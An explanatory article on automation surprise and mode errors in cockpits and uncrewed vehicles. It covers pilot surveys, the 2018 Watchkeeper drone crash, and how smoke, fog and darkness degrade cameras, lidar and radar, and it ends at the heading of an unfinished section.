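# Automation surprise and the limits of autonomous systems in smoke, darkness, heavy seas and lost communications

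## What is automation surprise, and what makes conditions degraded?

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something, or fails to do something, contrary to what the people relying on it expected. For example, an operator might fly a small drone under a road bridge to photograph the concrete. If the bridge blocks the radio signal, the drone follows its standing instruction to climb to 60 metres and fly home, and it hits the underside of the road. The operator is surprised, even though nothing in the drone had broken, the software followed its instruction exactly, and the operator may have set the 60-metre height that morning.

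The term "automation surprise" comes from research on airliner cockpits. It is usually cited to *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a chapter in a handbook of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes it as situations in which "actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system" surprise the crew. An airliner can therefore surprise its pilots by doing nothing, for example when it cruises past the point where it should have begun its descent.

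Pilots had complained of the experience for years. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload and errors. Woods and Sarter extended a list of Wiener's into a set of questions that pilots ask when they describe incidents. The best known is "What is it doing now?" Others are "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

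Woods and Sarter found that a sequence of events leads to such questions. It starts when someone makes a wrong entry or the automation changes its own state. From then on, what the crew expects the system to do differs from what it will do. Crews generally notice this mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for instance when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) includes this delay in its definition, in which the crew discovers the deviation only after noticing strange behaviour, which may already have had serious consequences.

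Automation can surprise even pilots who understand it well. One pilot in De Boer and Dekker's survey described an aircraft that can turn back towards the start of an approach if the crew programs a new approach while already flying one. The pilot understood why this happens but said that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

Woods and Sarter judged automation surprise most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just received an instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Their evidence came from pilots in the cockpit, who could feel the aircraft bank and hear the engines change. The operator of an uncrewed vehicle has only what comes over the radio link, so there is reason to expect the feedback problem to be worse, though the cockpit studies cannot show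 by how much.

An event is an automation surprise if it violates an expectation, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 234 airline reports of unexpected automation behaviour. In many of them the automation "performed as it had been programmed to perform", though some involved equipment that failed or froze.

### Modes and mode errors

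A mode is a setting or internal state that determines how a system responds to a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote was in TV mode.

Woods and Sarter define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds to the same input differently in different modes, so they don't classify it as either human error or machine failure.

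In a cockpit, it can be just as hard to tell which mode the automation is in, and a mistake is more dangerous. In one type of airliner, pilots used the same control and small display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked nearly identical to a descent of 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is roughly 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

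The psychologist Donald Norman and others developed the idea of mode error in the 1980s, before this generation of aircraft, largely from watching people use word processors and similar devices. Those devices responded only to keystrokes, so users had to do something to go wrong. Cockpit automation also changes mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it within safe limits, so a pilot can go wrong simply by failing to notice the change and step in. Woods and Sarter call these indirect mode changes and regard them as a major factor in breakdowns between crews and automation. The drone under the bridge made such a change when it switched from manual flight to its return-home routine.

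Knowing the name of the current mode is therefore not enough to understand it. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), understanding a mode means knowing at least its goals and priorities, how the system turns inputs into outputs in that mode, and what conditions will switch the system to another.

### Automatic, remotely operated, autonomous

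"Automated" and "autonomous" describe who or what chooses the next action. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines an automated system as one that follows a rigid set of rules and leaves everything else to an operator, and an autonomous system as one that can formulate several courses of action and select among them. A boat that holds a compass heading until someone changes it is automated, while one that computes three routes around a fishing fleet and takes one of them is autonomous for that task.

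A remotely operated vehicle is controlled by a person who makes the decisions from somewhere else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definitions the National Academies reproduce, distinguishes remote control, in which the operator watches the vehicle directly, from teleoperation, in which the operator relies on sensory feedback. In smoke, an operator watching from a hill loses sight of the vehicle, while a teleoperator may still have a picture, though only as good as the vehicle's camera can get.

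Most real systems mix these arrangements. The International Maritime Organization defines four degrees of ship autonomy, from crewed ships with some automated processes to ships that make all decisions themselves, and accepts that a ship may operate at several of them during a single voyage. Under a British industry code, different functions on the same vessel may also have different levels of control. A survey ship might therefore hold its own course while someone ashore points the sonar and decides when to give way. Similarly, a self-driving car may send a request to a remote employee to confirm a route around a road closure. In this arrangement, known as remote assistance, the employee advises and the car still does the driving.

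Calling a whole vehicle "autonomous" is therefore not very informative. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the "levels" of self-driving, lists the word as deprecated, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Mixing human and automated control also creates more modes. Each time control of a function passes between person and machine, the same command can start to mean something different, and somebody has to notice the change.

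### Where surprises come from

Trippe and Mauro reason that a surprised pilot either had a wrong mental model of how the automation behaves or applied a sound model to wrong information. When a vehicle acts on its own sensing, it helps to distinguish three pictures that can be wrong, and the drone under the bridge can illustrate each.

The operator may misunderstand how the machine behaves. Perhaps they knew that the drone would return home if it lost the signal, but didn't know, or had forgotten, that it would climb first.

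The machine's picture of the world may also be wrong. A drone estimates its surroundings from sensors and stored maps, and that estimate may show open air where the bridge is. Even an operator who knew every line of the software could be surprised, because the false estimate is invisible from outside. Trippe and Mauro name undetected sensor failures as one cause of surprise in airliners. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) cites an argument that a core deficiency of present autonomous systems is the lack of any mechanism for detecting unforeseen situations and adapting to them. Information theory offers ways to measure how unexpected an observation is. The simplest, Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the observation, so it is only as reliable as the model. An observation assigned a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits,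 and one assigned a probability of 1 scores zero.

The last possibility is that the designers were wrong about the operating conditions. Climbing before flying home is a sensible rule over fields and houses, where nearly every obstacle is below the drone, but a bad one under a bridge. The drone might even have detected the concrete but had no rule for using that information. One reply Woods and Sarter heard from designers after breakdowns of this general type was that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true even if the design didn't suit the conditions.

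All of these explanations could apply to the same drone at the same time. Woods and Sarter insist that failures always have several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", and they see no progress in replacing blame for the pilot with blame for the designer. The differences between the explanations still matter for prevention, because better training corrects the operator's understanding but does not clear a blocked sensor.

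Operators are studied most often, and distance adds to their difficulties. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, warns that remote operators may misunderstand the automation's limits and miss the short window for retaking control. Bystanders are in a worse position. For example, a driver behind a self-driving car that stops at a green light has no training on the system and no display to explain the stop. Designers are usually the last to be surprised, when they read the logs and find that the system applied their rule in a situation they had never considered.

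### Degraded conditions and the vocabulary of limits

Degraded conditions are circumstances that reduce what a system can sense, control or communicate. Smoke over a wildfire, for example, can hide the ground from a drone's camera. Heavy seas and icing mainly reduce control, and jamming disrupts communication. Whether conditions count as degraded depends on the equipment, since darkness severely limits an ordinary camera but barely affects a lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light.

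Such conditions make the task harder, and they can also go unnoticed because of the automation. Woods and Sarter point out that automation can compensate for trouble silently, as when an autopilot corrects for uneven lift caused by ice on the wings. The aircraft flies level and the crew sees nothing wrong until the autopilot nears the limit of its authority. The crew then has to take over, with little warning, an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The demands on their attention jump at the same moment, because a process with more trouble in it takes more monitoring and communication to manage, and a display that is only awkward on a calm day becomes a real burden.

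A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE's definition, as quoted by the American standards body ANSI (2018), calls these "the specific conditions" for a given system or feature. A driverless shuttle might have an ODD of certain mapped streets, in daylight, below 40 kilometres per hour and without snow. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on draft UN rules, explains that manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Degraded conditions can lie inside or outside an ODD. The shuttle's designers may have allowed for drizzle but not for a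 cloudburst, and one can turn into the other during a trip.

Lost link is the loss of communication between an uncrewed vehicle and its human operator, as when a patrol boat passes behind a headland and the picture on the operator's screen freezes. A vehicle under continuous remote control then loses its only source of decisions. A more autonomous vehicle may continue its task, which can surprise the operator in a different way.

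A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer carry out its task normally. For example, a car whose main sensor is caked in slush might slow down and pull over. SAE International (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, defines fallback as a response by either the user or the automated system after a relevant failure or on leaving the ODD. According to a note to the definition, driving and fallback are distinct functions, and the ability to perform one does not necessarily include the ability to perform the other. A system may therefore drive faultlessly for months and still depend on a human to respond when something breaks.

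The minimal risk condition is the stable state that a fallback is meant to reach, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder or an aircraft circling at a safe height. The car can stay there for hours, but the aircraft can circle only while its fuel or battery lasts. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes SAE's definition, which gives the purpose as to "reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not be completed. That is a weaker aim than the term "minimal risk" suggests. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a criticism of the term as ambiguous.

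UN drafters have since moved towards more modest language. A proposed amendment of May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one part of the draft regulation with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". Commenting on the draft's reporting rules in *ADS* (2026), SAE International observed that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped just past a blind bend, as programmed, could therefore count as a successful fallback.

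## Why do trained operators misread what an automated system is doing?

Airline pilots must pass tests on the automation they use, but it still surprises them. Sarter and Woods (1993) investigated why this happens to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA. They focused on the flight management system, the computer that stores a planned route and can fly the aircraft along it.

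Of the 887 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. Two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Practice seemed to help, since 43% of the pilots with more than 1,200 hours of airline flying on that type of aircraft disagreed that the automation surprised them, compared with 14% of those with less. Because 85% of the pilots never answered, the percentages are a poor guide to how common surprises were, and the incidents that pilots described are more useful.

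In one report, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command. In 54 reports, the computer rejected what the pilot typed because the airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software, which did not all accept the same format.

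A survey can't reveal problems that pilots don't know they have, so Sarter and Woods also had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for the airline and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor in the other seat played both co-pilot and air traffic control. The researchers included events to test the weak spots the survey had found.

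Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse with unusual events. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. Below 64 knots, the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Otherwise it will push the levers forward again to reach take-off thrust. Three of the sixteen realised this when prompted. Four pilots got it right unprompted, but one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

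The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode close to the runway, which a pilot might have to do if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know any way to do this, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Later the researchers cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice.

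Many of these results are spoken answers rather than actions. A pilot who felt the throttles creeping forward might hold them back, as some said afterwards they would. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move is unlikely to be ready when they do. They also found more gaps in the experienced pilots' knowledge than the survey had led them to expect. One comment in the debriefings was "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods argue that a pilot can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so a gap can stay hidden for years.

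### Two explanations for the same mistake

Researchers disagree about whether pilots misread automation because of a problem in their own thinking and, if so, what that problem is. *Models of Automation Surprise* compares two accounts.

The first explanation, which Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010, starts with the individual operator's attention. Operators have little reason to check automation that works well day after day, so they check it less, attend to other things, and miss the signs when it does something unexpected. Parasuraman and Manzey assume that there is an ideal way for an operator to divide their attention, and they treat complacency as a departure from it.

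Rankin, Woltjer and Field put forward the other account in 2016, arguing that people interpret what they see in light of what they already think is happening. They fit new observations into that picture and revise it only when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. A pilot can therefore be watching closely and still be wrong, because the displays, the other crew members and the recent course of the flight all support the wrong picture. The remedy this account suggests is practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, whereas the first account suggests making operators less prone to complacency.

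De Boer and Dekker looked for points on which the accounts' predictions differ. They asked Dutch airline pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and to answer questions about it. Two hundred pilots returned the questionnaire, and 180 reported such an event.

| Question | Prediction if complacency is to blame | Prediction if people revise their picture late | What pilots reported |
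|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably after one event | Not necessarily | No change for 59%; a large fall for 9% |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alert 7%, a colleague 5% |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | Malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, lack of knowledge 19%, too much trust 12%, poor awareness 8% |

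De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second account fits better on all three questions. The answers about trust are the most persuasive, although pilots were rating afterwards how their own trust had changed. The result on who noticed is weaker than it looks because pilots were asked to recall a moment of surprise, so the survey could not capture deviations that nobody noticed. De Boer and Dekker also suggest that pilots may prefer to remember having resolved the problem unaided.

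The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Nearly two-thirds of pilots blamed a malfunction, which neither account predicts. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as misunderstandings of the system, arguing that certified aircraft equipment rarely breaks. That is plausible for many of the events, but the most common answer then supports their conclusion only after they have reinterpreted it. The percentages also seem to be calculated from different totals. Pilots mentioned too much trust 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 causes they listed but 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of events, it amounts to about 34 mentions, so pilots cited too much trust more often.

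The survey is better evidence on how often surprises happen and how serious they are. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts used it to estimate that a pilot has about three surprises a year and that they rarely have serious consequences. Only one of the reported events led to damage.

Asking pilots to explain a surprise tests what they know more directly than asking them what caused one. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which the automation was working properly but did something the crew had not expected. They analysed answers from 178 pilots, each asked to explain three of the five events.

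The easiest event to explain was one in which an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway and flew through the radio beam it was meant to follow. About 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, probably because the same thing can happen to a pilot flying by hand. About half did so for two events that depended on rules with no equivalent in manual flight, such as a mode that ignores a new altitude once the aircraft has begun levelling off at the old one. The share fell to 29% when a late runway change left a gap in the stored route, and to 21% when the aircraft missed an altitude restriction while descending. In both of these cases, the computer makes its calculations out of the pilot's sight.

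Neither rank nor hours in automated aircraft predicted the pilots' scores, although the captains averaged 9,435 hours and the first officers 2,080. Where the pilots had learned about automation made no detectable difference either. Overall, how they thought of the system accounted for about 29% of the variation in scores. Pilots who considered it more predictable gave better explanations, and for the missed altitude restriction, the better answers came from those who considered it both more predictable and more complex. The direction of cause is unclear, since a pilot who understands a system well will also find it more predictable.

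This seems to conflict with Sarter and Woods's survey, in which pilots with more flying hours reported fewer surprises. Both could be true if pilots learn from flying what the automation usually does, which is enough to prevent most surprises, but not why it does it.

### When the operator is somewhere else

A remote operator does not get the physical cues that a pilot gets in the cockpit, such as a change in vibration or a smell of burning, unless a sensor detects them and sends the signal over the link.

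In *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) used drones as a guide to how distance will affect the decisions of people supervising ships from shore. One problem is delay, because the vehicle takes time to process sensor data and the link takes time to transmit it. If a drone is flying at 30 metres per second and the video is one second late, the drone is already 30 metres past the position shown on the screen. A ship moves more slowly, which gives its operator longer to think, but it also takes a long time to turn or stop, so the operator has to decide earlier.

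Another difficulty is that a ship full of sensors can send more data than one person can follow. Lynch and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers expect one operator to look after several ships. Whenever the operator turns to another ship, they have to work out again what it is doing and which mode it is in.

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, distinguishes operators who steer a vessel from those who supervise it. Some supervisors follow the navigation data and judge for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the ship signals that it needs help. The review finds that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. A supervisor on standby has to deal with both at once while knowing the least about what has been happening.

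Accident statistics are consistent with this but explain little. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which unsafe acts made up 38% of the causal factors. Just over half of those acts were errors of judgement or decision. They argue that an investigator should start from such an error and ask why the decision made sense at the time, and they try to do this for a single crash in Wales.

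### The Watchkeeper crash of 13 June 2018

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that takes off and lands automatically. The UK's Defence Safety Authority investigated the crash of one, WK050, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the inquiry report in July 2019 in response to a freedom of information request, with some of the contractor's technical details removed. Lynch and colleagues used the report and advice from four specialists to reconstruct what the crew saw and thought. Their work had funding from Thales UK, part of the group that makes Watchkeeper, and three of the five authors had posts there.

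The flight was the fourth of six planned for a day of captaincy training at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Five people were in the ground control station, two more than the pilots were used to. The first pilot monitored the aircraft's systems and the second handled reconnaissance, including the camera. When gusts across the runway reached 15 knots, the first pilot decided to land early and told the second that there would be no deliberate manual aborts.

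The approach looked normal. The second pilot checked on the video that the runway was clear, then turned the camera backwards, a standard precaution against insects and debris. The aircraft came down beyond its planned touchdown point and drifted to the right. The second pilot first called the drift as left, perhaps because the camera was now facing backwards, then corrected the call. Air traffic control reported that the aircraft had touched down. Aircraft had strayed from the centre of this runway on earlier landings, so the drift did not seem alarming.

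However, the aircraft had not registered the landing. Watchkeeper's software infers ground contact from altitude and acceleration, as The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) had explained after an earlier accident. When the set period for detecting contact ran out, the landing system aborted the landing, as its designers intended, and began a go-around (a climb away to make another attempt). An alert appeared on the display that shows the stages of the landing, but none of the crew noticed it.

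The crew were absorbed in the video, which showed the aircraft leaving the runway and then grass beneath it. The aircraft appeared stationary to them, and they concluded that it had landed on the grass. They knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed much faster on grass than on a runway, so they believed they had to cut the engine quickly. The second pilot called the emergency code words to abort. The first pilot announced an abort and engine cut, and the spare pilot, standing behind them, said "engine cut" as well.

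The first pilot then pressed the manual abort button, but the aircraft did not respond because it was already aborting. Lynch and colleagues' main account puts this press four seconds after the automatic abort, though elsewhere they give the gap as two seconds. About two seconds after pressing the abort button, the first pilot pressed the engine cut button twice, when the aircraft was 40 feet up and climbing. It glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. The emergency lasted six seconds, from the end of the period for detecting ground contact to the engine cut.

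The inquiry named the pilot's engine cut as the cause of the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its automatic go-around and climbed away, and the crew could have told it to try again. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the inquiry's sentence on this, which begins "Had no action been taken by the crew". Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* says the drone would have completed the go-around if the crew had taken control. Forces News evidently reversed the meaning, because an automatic go-around doesn't need anyone to take control.

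This was a mode error of the kind Woods and Sarter described in airliners. Cutting the engine is sensible when an aircraft is sliding across grass but disastrous when it is climbing. All three of their conditions for automation surprise were also present: the aircraft had acted without a new instruction, the inquiry found that the crew did not know enough about the landing system, and the alert was easy to miss.

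Both accounts of surprise can be made to fit, but the second fits better. The crew did stop monitoring the display that mattered, as the complacency account would have it, but they were concentrating hard on what they took to be an emergency. Everything they noticed agreed with it: the call from air traffic control, the grass on the screen and the memory of earlier landings that had drifted. Even the dead abort button gave them no reason to doubt it, since an aircraft sitting on the grass would not have moved either. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hindsight in such a reconstruction, and nobody can be sure what the pilots were thinking during those six seconds.

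### Do more training and more information help?

There is some evidence that training and practice help. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots also did clearly better on three of the harder tasks. Lynch and colleagues cite a study in which simulator training improved people's understanding of how an automated system worked.

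On errors with flight management systems, the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, quoted by de Boer and Dekker, concluded that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". Part of the reason may be what the training covers. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 and found that the course taught recipes for particular tasks. Some pilots could correctly describe how the autothrottle behaved in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

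Mauro and colleagues want training to explain, for each mode, what the system controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. This is a sensible recommendation given their results, but they did not test whether pilots trained this way are surprised less often.

Simulators also cannot reproduce every failure. The Watchkeeper simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft's systems could produce 760 different failures and alerts, not counting combinations. It could not reproduce the combination that occurred on WK050, which left the runway, failed to register its landing and sent back misleading video at the same time. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, said after two Watchkeeper crashes in 2017 that the Ministry of Defence and Thales were not making the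 most of simulation.

The evidence on displays is also mixed. Lynch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Osga and McWilliams of a control station for uncrewed boats, in which extra visual and audio feedback improved performance on tasks such as avoiding collisions and responding to alarms. Osga and McWilliams also found that the view from the boat's rear camera could distract operators, and they warned of a high risk of mode errors.

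In the Watchkeeper crash, the crew could have seen that the aircraft was in the air from the flight mode, the altitude or the rate of climb, all of which were on the display along with the alert, but the video was more compelling. Sarter and Woods had similarly observed that an airliner's cockpit may contain all the relevant data, but a busy pilot still has to find them and put them together.

Lynch and colleagues suggest making the abort alert more prominent and adding a sound. They also suggest that crews may need to switch the video off during landing. This would have removed the picture that misled the crew of WK050, but depending on the timing, it might also have removed the view that the second pilot had used earlier in the same approach to check that the runway was clear.

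## How do smoke, darkness and heavy seas affect sensors and control?

The crew of WK050 misread a clear video picture. Smoke, darkness and rough water make the picture itself worse, both for a human operator and for software that steers by it. How much worse it gets depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera collects reflected light, and a thermal camera collects the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Lidar, radar and ultrasound sensors send out laser light, radio waves and sound respectively, and measure distances from the echoes.

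### Smoke and fog

Each metre of smoke or fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. After a distance *d*, the fraction left is exp(−β*d*), where the extinction coefficient β describes how thick the smoke or fog is. Engineers usually calculate β from the visibility, defined as the distance at which an object's contrast with its background falls to 5%. This makes β about 3 divided by the visibility, the value that *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses to simulate lidar in fog.

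With a visibility of 10 m, β is about 0.3 per metre. Lidar light travels to the target and back, so for a target 10 m away it covers 20 m, and only exp(−6), or about 0.25%, of it survives. For a target at 5 m the share is 5%, and at 2 m it is 30%. This loss adds to the normal weakening of an echo with distance. The calculation assumes that the laser's near-infrared light fades as fast as visible light, which is roughly true in fog. Smoke particles are often finer than fog droplets, so a lidar may do somewhat better in smoke than calculated here.

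Light from an object crosses the fog only once to reach a camera, but the fog also scatters daylight into the lens. With 10 m visibility, a pixel showing an object 10 m away receives 5% of the object's light plus 95% of the fog's brightness. Brightening the picture amplifies both, so the object doesn't stand out any more from the fog.

Lidar has a similar problem with backscatter, the laser light that droplets reflect straight back to the sensor. Droplets just in front of the lidar can return a stronger echo than a car 30 m away, because their light crosses hardly any fog. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo will then place a surface in empty air. Fog can therefore hide a real obstacle and create a false one, so a vehicle might brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. One remedy is to record the whole returning signal, in which the car may still appear as a small peak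 after the large one from the fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) is a dataset for developing software that finds these smaller peaks. It includes 12,000 simulated foggy frames from eight virtual towns.

Radar works much better because waves that are much longer than the particles in their way scatter very little. According to *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing driving software, a typical car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Lidar wavelengths are about the size of the smallest droplets or shorter, so fog scatters them strongly. *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data. The physics supports that choice, but it means the dataset can't be used to check whether radar really works in fog.

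Longer wavelengths also help within the infrared. In a laboratory fog chamber, *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) compared a standard near-infrared lidar with one using longer mid-infrared waves. The mid-infrared lidar could still map a steel target 1.62 m away when noise had completely obscured the near-infrared image. Thermal cameras use even longer wavelengths, which pass well through most smoke but less well through fog, because fog droplets can be about as large as the waves. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) recommends thermal sensing for firefighting robots because smoke, flames and shimmering hot air all degrade cameras and lidar. Fire can also interfere with thermal cameras, since a hot background may hide objects in front of it.

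Heavy rain is an exception to the rule about wavelength. Raindrops are millimetres across, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy rain as a source of interference for millimetre-wave radar. Radar also gives a coarser picture than lidar. By the paper's figures, lidar can separate directions a few hundredths of a degree apart, whereas millimetre-wave radar needs 1 to 3 degrees. At 50 m, that is 0.9 to 2.6 m, so a pedestrian standing beside a lamp post may merge with it in the radar image.

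### Robots tested in smoke

Outdoor test results are consistent with the physics. In *AF-RLIO*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2025) drove a small wheeled robot through an area filled with dense smoke and checked its position estimates against precise satellite positioning. When the robot relied on lidar and motion sensors, its estimate failed as soon as it entered the smoke, and the average error was 12.8 m. Replacing lidar with radar reduced the error to 0.67 m. Using both radar and lidar all the time gave 0.63 m, and switching between them gave 0.55 m. These results come from a single smoke recording, so the small differences between the three methods that used radar may not be meaningful, but lidar clearly failed without radar.

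*LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers recorded a route with lidar on a clear day, then spread chemical smoke over an area 20 m square and had the robot repeat the route using radar. The robot stayed close to the original path, but it is hard to know how close because the smoke also disabled the lidar-based method they would normally have used to measure its true position.

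The effect of smoke depends on the distances involved in the task. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models that interpret images and text could steer a simulated robot through a building during an evacuation alarm. To calibrate the smoke, they counted how many of 117 large objects stayed visible from eight fixed viewpoints. With a visibility of 10 m, 113 did, because few objects in a room are that far away. The number fell to 78 at 5 m and 30 at 2.5 m. These counts were calculated by treating an object as visible if at least 5% of its light got through the simulated smoke, so they don't measure the AI models' performance.

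The models' own runs showed a comparable loss. In the thickest smoke, the share of a building's objects that came clearly into view fell by 25 percentage points for the eight open-weight models (published for anyone to run) and by 39 points for the three closed ones. Both groups lost roughly 60% of what they saw in clear air, but the closed models had seen more there. In smoke, the models chose no worse among the rooms they had entered, but they reached the building's safest rooms less often.

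### Darkness

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average will vary by about √*N* from one exposure to the next, so noise is proportionally larger in dim light. In the simulated camera that La Malfa and colleagues used, the brightest pixels register 5,000 photons in an office lit at 400 lux, with random variation of about 71, or 1.4%. At 1 lux, the minimum for emergency lighting on escape routes, the same pixels register about 12 photons. The random variation is then 3.5 photons, and the camera's electronics add noise equivalent to another 3. Together they come to more than a third of the signal. Brightening the image amplifies the noise just as much.

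At 1 lux, 104 of the 117 objects were still detectable by a standard signal-to-noise test, and the share of objects that came into view during the models' runs fell by only 7 to 12 percentage points. But the share of these that the models recorded correctly on their maps fell by about 30 points. Darkness left objects in view but made them hard to recognise, whereas smoke had mostly hidden them.

A longer exposure collects more photons, and quadrupling it doubles the signal relative to photon noise, but the camera may move in the meantime. A drone flying at 2 metres per second covers 2 cm in a hundredth of a second and 20 cm in a tenth, enough to blur a nearby branch. Turning is worse because it blurs objects at every distance. If the drone turns at 30 degrees per second, a tenth of a second shifts the view by 3 degrees, or 17 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees. The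 drone therefore has to fly slowly or work with noisy or blurred images.

Lidar, radar, ultrasound and thermal cameras all work without daylight, but lidar and radar can use tens of watts, which is too much for a very small drone. In *AsterNav*, Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026) tried a lighter alternative on a drone 21 cm across. The drone projects a pattern of infrared dots and photographs them through a lens fitted with a patterned mask. Out-of-focus dots appear blurred, and the mask makes the shape of the blur vary with distance. A neural network trained on 100,000 synthetic images uses these shapes to estimate the distance to objects.

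The drone completed 43 of 45 flights without hitting anything. It completed 28 of 30 indoors, in light comparable to a moonless night, on courses that included matte black boxes and a rope 6 mm thick, and all 15 in a dark forest. Five faster forest flights, at up to 3.5 metres per second, also succeeded, but Singh and colleagues left them out of the total because there were so few. The system measures distance well only up to about 2 m, which the drone covers in less than 0.6 seconds at its top speed.

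Singh and colleagues attribute the failures to poor tuning, wind and the system that held the drone's position, rather than to the new distance sensor. That system relied on a separate downward-facing sensor that tracks the ground. Darkness still caused problems for this sensor, which the experiment was not testing. Even with a small lamp lighting the ground, the drone often drifted or failed to start. The total of 45 presumably also leaves out attempts in which the drone never took off.

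### An ultrasound drone in fog, snow and darkness

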